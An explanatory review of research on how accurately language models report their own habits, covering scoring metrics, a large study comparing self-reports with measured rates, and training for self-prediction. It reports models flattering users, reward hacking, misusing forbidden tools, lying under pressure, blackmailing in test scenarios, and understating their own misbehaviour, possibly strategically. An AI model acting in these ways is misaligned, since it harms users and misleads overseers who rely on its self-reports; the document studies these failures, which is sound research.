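# How accurately language models report their own behaviour and past tendencies

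## What it takes for a model to report its own habits

Large language models are programs that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and then train further to act as assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude. People often ask these assistants how often they hedge, whether they flatter users, or whether they would admit a mistake. The models answer fluently, often with a percentage. A self-report is anything a model states about its own behaviour, tendencies or performance, and a growing body of research compares self-reports with what the models do. Much of this research borrows the word metacognition from psychology, where it means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers who study language models use the word in many different ways.

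Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, point out that behavioural tests cover only a small fraction of the situations a model may encounter in use. Long tasks with tools are especially expensive to test. A developer who cannot test a situation may want to ask the model what it would do, but the value of the answer depends on what information the model can draw on.

### A habit is a rate

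A single response either contains a hedge ("this may depend on your circumstances") or doesn't, so saying that a model hedges on 40% of legal questions describes many responses. To get that figure, someone has to collect legal questions, sample the model's answers, mark each answer by a fixed rule and count the ones that hedge. The 40% is a measured rate, and the kind of situation it applies to, here legal questions, is a condition.

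Measurements of a model's habits are more specific than the everyday words for those habits. Sycophancy, for example, means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Blandfort and Pawar measure it with MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 exam subjects. The model answers 20 questions in a subject, and a simulated user insists that a different option is correct. The measured rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model then abandons. Each subject is one condition. A different form of pushback or different settings of the same model might well give different rates.

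A model in a new conversation normally can't work out how often it apologises by thinking back, as a person could. It has its weights, which are the numbers set by training, and the text of the current conversation. Neither contains any record of the other conversations the same model is having that day.

Memory features change this only a little. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets a developer give Claude a directory of files that it can read and edit across conversations. Willison, who writes about AI software, reported in September 2025 that memory in the Claude app worked through two functions that searched the user's own past chats. Such records cover only one application or one user, so they don't show how the model behaves with everybody else.

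A language model generates each word or word-piece in a forward pass, which is one run of its computation on the input text. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a forward pass can hold information about the response the model is about to produce, but that no single pass contains the rate of a behaviour across many situations. This may be a deeper obstacle to self-report. On this account, the weights contain a habit only in the way that a cyclist's reflexes contain a tendency to brake late. Blandfort and Pawar offer this as an interpretation and did not test it directly. They propose training a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to see whether it can predict the model's own rates.

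### Four questions that sound alike

"How often do you do X?" asks for a rate. To check the answer, researchers need many sampled responses in each condition.

A model makes a self-prediction when it answers a question such as "What will you do on this prompt?" One response in a fresh conversation can confirm or refute the prediction, though several are needed if the model's answers vary from run to run. A model can get better at self-prediction without getting much better at reporting how often it behaves in a given way. When Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama-3.3-70B to predict properties of its responses to single prompts, its accuracy on new categories of behaviour rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between the rates it reported and the rates they measured rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

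Asking a model how likely its answer is to be right brings in facts outside the model. A model with a perfect view of its own workings could still be wrong about the date of a battle, because the correct answer depends on when the battle happened. A model can also judge that a question is hard from the question alone, without using any knowledge of itself.

When a model is asked what it just did, it often has a record to consult, since its earlier words and actions are still in the conversation. Reading that record correctly is a separate skill. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tests it with a task from human psychology. The model works through word pairs, sometimes receiving the second word and sometimes making it up, and must later identify which words were its own. In one version, the questions come only after a block of 20 or 40 pairs. Even a model that read the transcript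 perfectly would learn only what it wrote, not how it came to write it.

### Where a correct answer could come from

The simplest source is text about AI. Training data contains a great deal of writing on how chatbots behave, including complaints that they hedge and flatter. A model that has learned from this writing can produce a sensible description of its own habits simply because it resembles other assistants. Blandfort and Pawar remark that a human respondent cannot have learned their self-image from descriptions of other respondents.

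Developers also train models in how to describe themselves. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4o stating that it is GPT-4o from OpenAI, which is true and very likely came from its training or its instructions. Character training can cover more than names. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, asks Claude to try to predict its own behaviour accurately when asked. This instruction does not tell the model how often it behaves in a given way, and the same document warns that training may leave a model with flawed values it is unaware of.

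A model's most straightforward source of information about its habits is a record of its behaviour, such as the current conversation, a memory file, or a table of test results that a researcher pastes into the prompt. Anyone who can read the record can use it, so a model can answer correctly from one without introspection.

Binder and colleagues describe how internal simulation might work. Suppose someone asks a model whether its answer to a certain prompt would be an even number. The model internally computes its answer, then computes whether that answer is even, and outputs only the last result. This method suits questions about single prompts. To report how often it does something, the model would have to simulate its responses to a representative sample of prompts and average over the randomness in those responses before answering.

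Finally, a model might have access to internal states relevant to the question, such as a signal of uncertainty that arises while it works out an answer. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that such access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. Another review, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the results mixed.

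### Privileged access

A model has privileged access when it has information about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs and records lacks. The idea comes from philosophy of mind. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with hunger. You know you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to go by your face, your words or a physiological measurement.

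Researchers disagree about how well equipped the observer should be.

- Binder and colleagues compare the model with a stronger model that has the first model's training data and receives the same question. If the stronger model cannot report the fact and the first model can, the first model has it by introspection. (In their experiments the second model gets examples of the first model's behaviour, which they treat as roughly equivalent.)
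- Aoki and colleagues give the observer only the model's input and output texts. They add that the model's internal states must encode the fact.
- Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, count cost. The model's route to the information must be more reliable than any process that a third party without special knowledge could run with the same amount of computation or less.

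An outsider can always measure a model's habit by sampling enough responses, so whether the model has privileged knowledge of that habit depends heavily on how much the outsider may sample. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes this point about an experiment on how heavily models weigh different factors in their choices. The weights are hidden from an observer confined to one conversation, but not from one who can sample the model's choices. With unlimited sampling, an outsider can learn any rate the model could report. It is therefore more useful to limit the sampling and test whether the model can give, in one answer, a rate that an outsider could not estimate as well with the same effort.

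A correct self-report is not enough to show introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) counts a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the internal state it describes. Song and colleagues object that this definition is too loose. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person's report of a fever meets the definition, but anyone in the room could have read the same thermometer.

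*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) requires a model's self-report to be grounded as well as accurate, meaning that a different internal state would have produced a different report. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" may be right without meeting this condition, since training could have taught it the phrase. The internal state must also influence the report within the model, not through the model's earlier outputs. A model that notices its own strange replies and concludes that a user has broken through its safeguards doesn't meet this second condition, because it relies on text that any observer could read.

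Some researchers define introspection as more than privileged access. Singh and colleagues also require that the model represent its own states as states, and they note that internal simulation would give a model privileged access without such representation. This further requirement matters less to someone who only wants to know a model's habits. But both disputes lead to the conclusion of *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) that accurate behaviour alone often cannot establish introspection.

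A model can misreport its habits even when it has the information to report them correctly. Blandfort and Pawar identify eight points at which a self-prediction can fail, from the researcher's wording to the scoring of the behaviour. A model that understates how often it hedges may have no access to the rate, but it may also have taken "hedging" to mean formal disclaimers while the scorer counted every "probably". Training may have pushed it towards flattering answers, or the researchers may have sampled too few responses to measure the rate accurately.

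### Scoring single answers

When a model attaches a probability to an answer, calibration and discrimination both matter. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. Three scores are common, and in their formulas N is the number of answers, pᵢ is the stated probability that answer i is right, and oᵢ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

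- Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)². It mixes calibration and discrimination. Zero is perfect, and a constant 50% earns 0.25.
- Expected calibration error = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence; n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and the other two terms are the bin's share of right answers and its average confidence.
- AUROC = P(p₊ > p₋) + ½ P(p₊ = p₋), where p₊ belongs to a randomly chosen right answer and p₋ to a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

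A model that is right on 70% of questions and states 70% confidence every time has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Its confidence is correct on average but useless for deciding which answers to check. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) shows the opposite fault in the older model GPT-3.5, which had an AUROC of 0.778 but was more confident than it was accurate.

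Yes-or-no reports need different tools, taken from signal detection theory. Suppose an overseer asks a model after each task whether it made an error. The hit rate H is the share of tasks with an error on which the model answers "yes", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of tasks without an error on which it answers "yes". The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve.

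- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F). Zero means that the model's answers do not separate the two kinds of case at all.
- Criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]. A positive value means a leaning towards "no".

A model with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2 and a criterion of about 0. A model with 50% hits and 2.3% false alarms also has a d′ of about 2, but its criterion is about 1. The second model separates good work from bad equally well but reports far fewer of its errors. A related measure, meta-d′, applies the same approach to confidence ratings. Liu and colleagues describe the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ as a measure of efficiency, where 1 means the ratings capture all the information that was available for the answers.

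### Scoring reported habits

For rates, let sᵢ be the rate the model states for condition i, mᵢ the measured rate, C the number of conditions, and s̄ and m̄ the averages.

- Correlation across conditions: r = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ (mᵢ − m̄)²]. It shows whether the stated rates rise and fall with the measured ones, and it ignores their overall level.
- Mean absolute error = (1/C) Σ |sᵢ − mᵢ|, the typical size of a miss.
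- Signed bias = (1/C) Σ (sᵢ − mᵢ). A negative value means that the model understates.
- Noise ceiling = √reliability, where reliability is the share of the variance in measured rates that reflects real differences between conditions and not the luck of sampling. It is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach.

An invented example shows how these scores can conflict. Suppose a model's measured hedging rates in four topics are 10, 20, 40 and 70%. The example also includes two possible self-reports, A and B, and a third set of figures given in answer to the same question about AI assistants in general.

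| Topic | Measured (%) | Report A (%) | Report B (%) | "AI assistants in general" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 10 | 5 | 35 | 12 |
| History | 20 | 10 | 35 | 22 |
| Law | 40 | 20 | 35 | 38 |
| Medicine | 70 | 35 | 35 | 60 |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | 0 (by convention) | above 0.99 |
| Mean absolute error (points) | | 17.5 | 20 | 4 |
| Signed bias (points) | | −17.5 | 0 | −2 |

Report A halves every rate. It ranks the topics perfectly, so an overseer could use it to decide where to look first, but anyone who took its figures literally would expect half the hedging that occurs. Report B gives every topic the same rate, which is correct on average but doesn't rank the topics. Its correlation is undefined because a constant has no variance, but Blandfort and Pawar score such a report as zero.

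The noise ceiling depends on how much the rates differ between topics and how many responses are used to estimate them. If the true rates were 10, 20, 40 and 70% and researchers sampled 20 answers per topic, reliability would be about 0.86 and the ceiling about 0.93. If the true rates were 30, 35, 40 and 45%, the same number of samples would give a ceiling of about 0.46, so even a perfect self-report would appear only moderately accurate. Blandfort and Pawar discard cases with a reliability below 0.5.

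The figures for AI assistants in general have by far the smallest error, although the question behind them was not about the model. This can happen whenever assistants share a pattern, such as hedging more about medicine than about cooking. If the model had given 12, 22, 38 and 60% as its own rates, its report would have been accurate but would not have been evidence of self-knowledge, because a general idea of AI assistants would have produced the same numbers. Self-knowledge depends on where a report came from as well as on its accuracy, and it shows most clearly where a model departs from the common pattern. If this model, unlike other assistants, hedged on 60% of cooking questions and reported that rate, the general figure of 12% could not explain its answer. Careful studies therefore ask the same question about assistants in general, or ask it of other models, before crediting a model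 with self-knowledge.

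## Models' estimates of their own rates, tested against controls

Blandfort and Pawar's September 2026 study is the most direct test of whether models can accurately estimate how often they behave in particular ways. Its main finding is that a model's answers about itself predict its behaviour only weakly, and that its answers about AI agents in general predict it about as well. The study covers nine behavioural evaluations and twelve model entries. Six entries are small or mid-sized models, such as Llama-3.3-70B. The other six come from running three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without reasoning, where the model works through a problem in writing before it answers.

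### The protocol on one evaluation

The sycophancy evaluation measures how often Llama-3.3-70B drops a correct answer when a simulated user pushes back, with a separate rate for each of 57 exam subjects. Blandfort and Pawar used 34 of the subjects to choose prompt wordings and other settings, and kept the other 23 as a test set.

They then asked the model to predict its own rate. In the simplest version of the question, they described the situation, named the subject, and asked in how many of 100 such cases the model would switch to the user's option. Llama answered 0 for every subject. Its measured rates differed between subjects, so this answer was wrong, and it scored zero because it was constant.

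Next they showed Llama the exact exam questions and the pushback, one at a time, and asked how likely it was to switch its answer on each. They averaged its estimates over the 20 questions in each subject to get a predicted rate for that subject. These predictions correlated with Llama's measured rates at +0.20. The average of the other models' measured rates correlated with Llama's at +0.37, so the other models' behaviour predicted where Llama switches better than Llama's own estimates did.

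The other eight evaluations follow the same steps with different behaviours.

- Capability: the share of exam questions the model gets right in each subject.
- Reward hacking: the exam reveals how many points each option earns, and the model picks the best-paid option although it believes that option is wrong.
- Discrimination (a benchmark called DiscrimEval): the model makes yes-or-no decisions about loans, jobs or parole. The score is the gap in favourable answers between one group of applicants and 40-year-old white men.
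- Misuse under pressure (PropensityBench): an agent with tools comes under growing pressure to use a forbidden tool where a safe one would also work.
- Policy violation (τ²-bench): the model plays an airline agent and makes a booking change that its instructions forbid, while a simulated customer keeps pushing.
- Hand-offs: how often the model passes the customer to a human in the same recorded conversations.
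- Lying under pressure (MASK): the model asserts something that it denies when the question comes without pressure.
- Agentic misalignment: the model blackmails someone, leaks documents or lets a person die in scenarios that Anthropic wrote.

Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen ways of predicting these rates. They averaged the correlations over pairs of a model and an evaluation, leaving out pairs whose measured rates were too noisy or nearly constant. They scored the test set only once, after writing down thirteen outcomes they expected. Nine of these expectations were right, one was partly right and three were wrong.

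### What more information adds

When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of +0.04 with their measured rates. They gave much the same predictions when asked again, with a reliability between 0.8 and 0.95, so unstable answers can't explain the low correlation. The correlation rose to +0.22 when the models were asked indirectly, by having to choose which of two situations was more likely to make them act in the given way.

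For a second set of predictions, the model received its measured rates on some conditions as worked examples and predicted its rates on others, which gave +0.19. Showing the model the exact test items gave +0.24, the best result for any direct question about itself. The typical prediction still reached only 27% of its noise ceiling.

Showing a model the exact items gives it several kinds of information at once, including an explanation of how the test works. Blandfort and Pawar gave six models the explanation alone, without any items. The models' predictions got slightly worse, if anything, so the gain came from reading the particular questions.

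If a model had some inner knowledge of its habits, it should learn more from its own history than another model would. But Claude Sonnet 4, which was not one of the models under test, did better than they did with the same histories, reaching a correlation of +0.28. That might only mean that Claude Sonnet 4 is good at spotting patterns, so Blandfort and Pawar also had six of the tested models read their own and each other's histories, in all 36 combinations. The average correlation was +0.24 when a model read its own history and +0.25 when it read another's. This is stronger evidence than the Claude Sonnet 4 result because it holds the reader's skill constant.

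In the same study, watching models act in new scenarios worked no better overall than asking them about their behaviour. GPT-5.5 wrote the scenarios from a description of each situation, the model under test acted in them, and a grader counted the behaviour. This was the most expensive method, and it reached only +0.14. It did well on agentic misalignment, at +0.56, but that fell to +0.27 when GPT-5.5 could see the original test items. The scenario writer copied the look of the originals, such as an inbox full of emails, but seldom recreated the pressure. In the original versions of the scenario about letting a person die, some models did the harmful thing up to 85% of the time, but models behaved well in nearly every copy. A rate measured in one situation may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in a similar-looking one.

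### Changing whom the question is about

In the central comparison, Blandfort and Pawar showed the models the exact items and varied only whom the question was about. Answers about what "capable AI agents in general" would do predicted each model's own behaviour at +0.28, and answers about what "you" would do predicted it at +0.24. The average difference ("you" minus "agents in general") was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to +0.03, so the data are consistent with at most a small advantage from asking about the model itself.

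The average of the other models' answers about themselves correlated at +0.35 with the target model's behaviour. Averaging many answers cancels some of the noise in each, so a group could predict better than an individual for that reason alone. In a one-to-one comparison, which avoids this problem, each model's answers correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and at +0.25 with the behaviour of other models, a self-advantage of +0.02.

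The average of other models' measured behaviour did best, at +0.53. Blandfort and Pawar use this average to estimate how much of a behaviour all models share, not as a standard that self-knowledge has to meet.

| Evaluation | Test conditions | "You", description only | "You", exact items | AI agents in general, exact items | Other models about themselves, exact items | Other models' measured rates |
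|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 23 | +0.03 | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Capability | 23 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.62 | +0.83 |
| Reward hacking | 23 | +0.02 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.53 | +0.89 |
| Discrimination | 33 | −0.11 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.29 | +0.31 |
| Misuse under pressure | 10 | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.28 | +0.46 |
| Policy violation | 7 | +0.01 | +0.11 | −0.09 | +0.24 | −0.09 |
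| Hand-offs | 7 | +0.08 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.21 | +0.38 |
| Lying under pressure | 9 | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.17 | +0.73 |
| Agentic misalignment | 24 | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| Mean | | +0.04 | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 | +0.53 |

A sceptic could object that the general question was not really general. The description of the situation still addressed the model as "you", so the model might have imagined itself in the situation and reported the result as a fact about AI agents. Blandfort and Pawar tested this by rewriting the descriptions in the third person. With no "you" anywhere before the final question, answers about the model itself and answers about a typical assistant were equally accurate, whether or not the models saw the exact items. (The test items themselves stayed as they were.)

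However, the two questions produce different answers. Asked about themselves from a description alone, the models gave exactly 0 in 72% of their answers. When the same question was about assistants instead, they did so in 49%. From reading the replies, Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models answer a question about "you" by stating their policy ("I would not") and a question about assistants by giving an estimate. If self-knowledge caused the difference, it should be largest where a model's behaviour differs most from that of other models, but Blandfort and Pawar found no such relation.

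In an early result that resembled self-knowledge, six models saw exam questions from the development data and predicted how a named model would score on them. Predictions correlated with the named model's results at +0.41 when models predicted their own scores and at +0.21 when they predicted another model's. But a model's predictions about another model correlated better with its own results (+0.28) than with the other model's (+0.21). Apparently, reading a question triggered the model's own way of working on it, which influenced the prediction whichever model was named. Blandfort and Pawar call this a kind of privileged information, though the model does not know it as a fact about itself. They had expected the self-advantage to be concentrated on capability and misuse, where it was +0.17 and +0.21 in development, but on the test set it was +0.03 and −0.11.

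### How much there was to know

If every model behaved alike, a model's failure to show self-knowledge would mean little, because there would be nothing specific to that model for it to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the model-specific share of a behaviour as 1 − (r_pool / c)², where r_pool is the correlation between one model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. If r_pool were 0.6 and c were 0.9, about 56% of the reliable variation would be specific to the model.

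The share is only about 0.04 on capability, because models largely find the same subjects hard. It is about 0.10 on reward hacking, 0.62 on misuse, 0.69 on hand-offs, 0.76 on discrimination and about 0.97 on policy violation. These are all upper bounds on what a model could report, because some of the variation may be stable but not something a model can describe.

The question about "you" beat the general question most clearly on policy violation and hand-offs, by about 0.20 each time, and these are also evaluations where models differ a great deal. Self-knowledge would produce this pattern, but other models' answers about themselves predicted the target's behaviour better than its own answers did on policy violation, and just as well on hand-offs. Each evaluation also has only seven test conditions, so a single model's correlation can easily fall anywhere between about −0.75 and +0.75 even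 when there is no real relationship. The models also saw only the opening of each conversation, so they had to forecast a long exchange as well as their own part in it.

Discrimination is a better test because it has a large model-specific share and 33 test conditions, and the models saw everything that defined each case. In this test, questions about "you" and questions about AI agents in general both scored +0.26.

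### A favourable bias

Asking models about "you" rather than AI agents in general consistently changed the level of their answers, which the correlations don't measure. On the six evaluations where a high rate is clearly bad, the description-only question produced rates 15 percentage points lower when it asked about "you" (95% interval 11 to 19). When the models could see the exact items, the gap was 9 points. Asking about "you" produced higher rates on capability, where a high rate is good, and made almost no difference on discrimination, where neither direction is flattering. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, but they had predicted in advance that models' self-reports would understate their actual rates.

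Models can greatly understate their own rates. On misuse under pressure, every model answered in every condition that it would not use the forbidden tool, and the estimates were on average 42 points too low. Explaining how the test worked did not help, as five of six models still answered exactly 0 throughout. On reward hacking, the explanation made the estimates worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average rate of 75% from the plain description, but 0% when the text described the behaviour as picking a wrong answer for points.

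Asking about AI agents in general removes much of this bias on average but does not make the estimates more accurate. When models answered from a description alone, the signed bias across all nine evaluations shrank from −19 points to −7, while the mean absolute error rose slightly, from 25 points to 27. Part of the reason is reward hacking, where self-reports were on average only 2 points too low and the general answers were 31 points too high. If a model overestimates how often AI agents misbehave, a shift in the flattering direction can bring its answer closer to the measured rate.

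An independent test of a different behaviour also found that models overrate themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), 24 models rated their own altruism at 77.5% on average but chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. Eighteen of them overstated their altruism by more than 5 percentage points. Grok-4-fast had the largest gap, with a self-rating of 89% and a measured rate of 56%. The size of these gaps depends partly on how the questionnaire score is converted into a percentage, because it doesn't measure quite the same thing as the rate of choices. The test also doesn't show whether the models would have rated other assistants just as highly. Blandfort and Pawar's data include that comparison, and it shows that the bias there is specific to "you".

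### Larger models and reasoning

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether frontier models report their own behaviour more accurately than smaller models do. They used only the four evaluations that need just text answers, because several frontier models hardly ever misbehaved on the agentic ones. When models were given only a description, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was 0.02 higher for frontier models than for smaller ones. The 95% interval was −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest advantage is still possible. The researchers had hoped to rule out an advantage of 0.05 or more, and they list this among their failed expectations.

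Another analysis leaves the same possibility open. Across the twelve entries, models with higher exam scores tended to give somewhat better description-only reports (a correlation of +0.48, p ≈ 0.12). This is weak evidence in either direction, because the sample is small and counts each of the three frontier models twice.

When shown the exact items, the frontier models scored +0.36 and the smaller ones +0.32. The frontier models did just as well when asked about AI agents in general, and their predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. For two of the three frontier models, reasoning improved both the predictions from exact items and the answers about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that any gains come from a better understanding of the questions and of how assistants behave. They tested only low-effort reasoning.

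The problem seems to persist in newer models. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, ran some quick experiments on the latest models in December 2026 and found that they underestimate their own capabilities. On an index of general capability, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 rated itself about as high as the much smaller Haiku 5.5 rated itself. The models barely revised their estimates even when they had web access and could test themselves by writing code. Variengien suggests that their views of themselves come more from text about earlier AI systems than from their own behaviour. That would also explain why Blandfort and Pawar found such similar answers from different models, though neither study traced the answers to training data.

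### Training a model on its own record

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for tracking its own tendencies, so models may never have been taught to do it. Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four open-weight models. On a large set of questions, they measured how much more often each model endorsed a behaviour when the endorsing answer was "yes" than when it was "no", a habit on which models differ. They then trained each model to look at a few example questions and state how often it would answer "yes" to questions of that kind, using the model's own measured rate as the correct answer.

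All four models became better at predicting their gaps on 40 categories of question that the training left out, but the training also changed the gaps.

| Model | Before training | After training, against its new behaviour | After training, against its old behaviour | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
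| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. The training labels describe the model as it was, and learning them produces a slightly different model. Measuring the new model and training again would change its behaviour once more. They say that the trained Llama partly describes its old behaviour. The printed figures show this more clearly for Qwen, whose reports fit its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, while Llama's reports fit its new behaviour better. In both cases, a researcher who checked the reports only against the training labels would have misjudged how well the model describes itself now.

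Training also made the models more typical, which can look like self-knowledge. After training, the correlation between Gemma's description-only reports on discrimination and its behaviour rose by 0.41. The average behaviour of other models, which doesn't depend on Gemma's reports, also predicted Gemma's behaviour better, by 0.12. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 that might be specific to Gemma. The same calculation gives gains of between 0.07 and 0.14 for the other three models. The models therefore learned something, but there was no consistent gain on capability or sycophancy, and predictions from exact items did not improve consistently.

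Training on single responses, the method Binder and colleagues introduced, did little to make reported rates more accurate in either Llama or Qwen3-30B. Qwen's accuracy in predicting features of its next answer rose from 34% to 70%, but the correlation between its reported and actual rates rose only from +0.13 to +0.20.

### How firm the negative result is

Two findings point to some self-specific signal. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether predictions from exact items still help once other models' behaviour is known, using a partial correlation to remove whatever the other models' average can explain. The remaining correlation was +0.12 overall, +0.15 on discrimination (95% interval +0.05 to +0.26) and +0.21 on sycophancy (+0.06 to +0.35). They had predicted the discrimination result in advance, but not the sycophancy result.

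Self-knowledge would produce such a remainder, but so would a good reading of the test questions that the models in this particular set don't share. The sycophancy figure is also hard to interpret because some models rated themselves as firm in exactly the subjects where they gave way. When the researchers learned the direction of each model's error from other subjects and corrected for it, the accuracy of one method that compares pairs of situations rose from +0.23 to +0.35 on the development data, so those models' answers did contain information about their behaviour, but in reverse.

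Floor effects limit the study. It excludes nine pairings of a model and an evaluation because the model never misbehaved in any test condition. GPT-5.5, for example, never used the forbidden tool in the misuse evaluation, with or without reasoning, and correctly said that it never would. Correlation cannot measure this accuracy because there is no variation to predict. However, models that did use the tool gave the same denial, so the denial alone could not distinguish them from models that did not.

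The study also cannot show whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. The agentic evaluations include conspicuous forbidden tools, and the benchmarks are public. If a frontier model behaved better because it recognised the test, its measured rate of misbehaviour would be lower than its rate in ordinary use, and its denial would look more accurate than it is.

No other group appears to have published a replication or a direct reply by early December 2026. The closest independent evidence is from *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which gave 11 models questionnaires about specific intentions and then tested their behaviour. Stated intentions about sycophancy correlated with sycophantic behaviour at +0.47 when the questionnaire and the test were in the same conversation, but the correlation collapsed when they were in separate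 ones. Within a conversation, a model's earlier answers can influence its later behaviour because they are part of the text it responds to. For honesty and implicit bias, stated intentions still predicted behaviour across separate conversations.

Kocielnik and colleagues also found that a model's sycophancy under given settings did not repeat from one conversation to the next. If the behaviour is unstable, there is no fixed tendency for a model to report. This does not easily explain Blandfort and Pawar's results, because they compared exam subjects instead of model settings and kept only rates that were reliable enough to predict. Kocielnik and colleagues did not use other models as a control, so their positive results may partly reflect general knowledge of how assistants behave.

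It is hard to tell whether models lack knowledge of their own behaviour or withhold it. Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive topics, in which the model sees a list of behaviours and says only how many of them it would do. Comparing answers for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives an estimated rate without requiring the model to admit to that behaviour. On four evaluations with the six smaller models, the estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with actual behaviour (95% interval −0.09 to +0.10). If the models were only reluctant to admit the behaviour, the estimates should have correlated with it.

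Other attempts to reduce the denials worked only for individual models. Asking in slang, with a remark that models do this all the time, brought the correlation between Llama 4 Maverick's answers on misuse and its behaviour to +0.47. The other models tested with this wording gave flat denials or noise. The clearest sign of suppression also came from misuse. When the models were shown the exact items, their answers scored +0.06 about themselves and +0.43 about AI agents in general. Their answers evidently reflected some knowledge of which situations lead agents to misbehave, but they did not apply it to themselves. However, the knowledge missing from their self-reports was general and would have been just as available to another model. Blandfort and Pawar accept that their experiments cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

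Looking inside the models may eventually help. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs. They applied the same change when four open-weight models filled in questionnaires about risk and when they performed risk-taking tasks. The directions that changed the models' reports were largely separate from those that changed their behaviour. A mismatch between the two can therefore arise because different parts of the model's computation produce them, without any attempt to hide something. A model may still have accurate information about its habits that the process behind its reports doesn't use.

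## Predicting a single response before giving it

Models do better when asked about a single response than about a rate. Binder and colleagues introduced the design that most of this research follows. They show a model a prompt, like "What is the next country: France, Japan, Portugal", and ask for one property of the answer it would give, such as its second letter. Then they give the model the prompt alone in a fresh conversation. If it answers "Somalia", the correct prediction was "o".

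The question has to be about a property of the answer, such as its second letter, because a model asked to predict its whole answer could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and just answer the prompt. Binder and colleagues also asked whether a number would be even, or whether the model would choose the option that brought in more money. They did not let the models reason in writing before answering.

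### Training models to predict themselves

Without special training, the models predicted their own responses about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer to that type of question, and they refused about half of the hypothetical questions. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six datasets and tested it on six others. The properties to predict stayed the same, so a model that had learned to predict the second letter of its Wikipedia completions now had to predict the second letter of the next animal in a list. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Part of the rise may have come from the model refusing less often, because a refusal to predict counted as a wrong prediction.

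A model could learn how it usually answers from 30,000 examples, but so could any other model. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the same kind of records about Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time, while Llama, the weaker model, predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, a 17-point advantage. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o. General ability can't explain these results, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. More data didn't remove the advantage either, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

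The trained models also learned something about how likely their answers were, even though each training example gave only the model's most likely answer and not its probability. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A calibrated prediction of the second letter would give "a" a probability of 70%. On a task like this, training Llama to predict itself cut the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 points to 8.7, while training for cross-prediction cut it only to 21.3. For Llama, the benefit was clear on first words and second letters but not on ethical choices.

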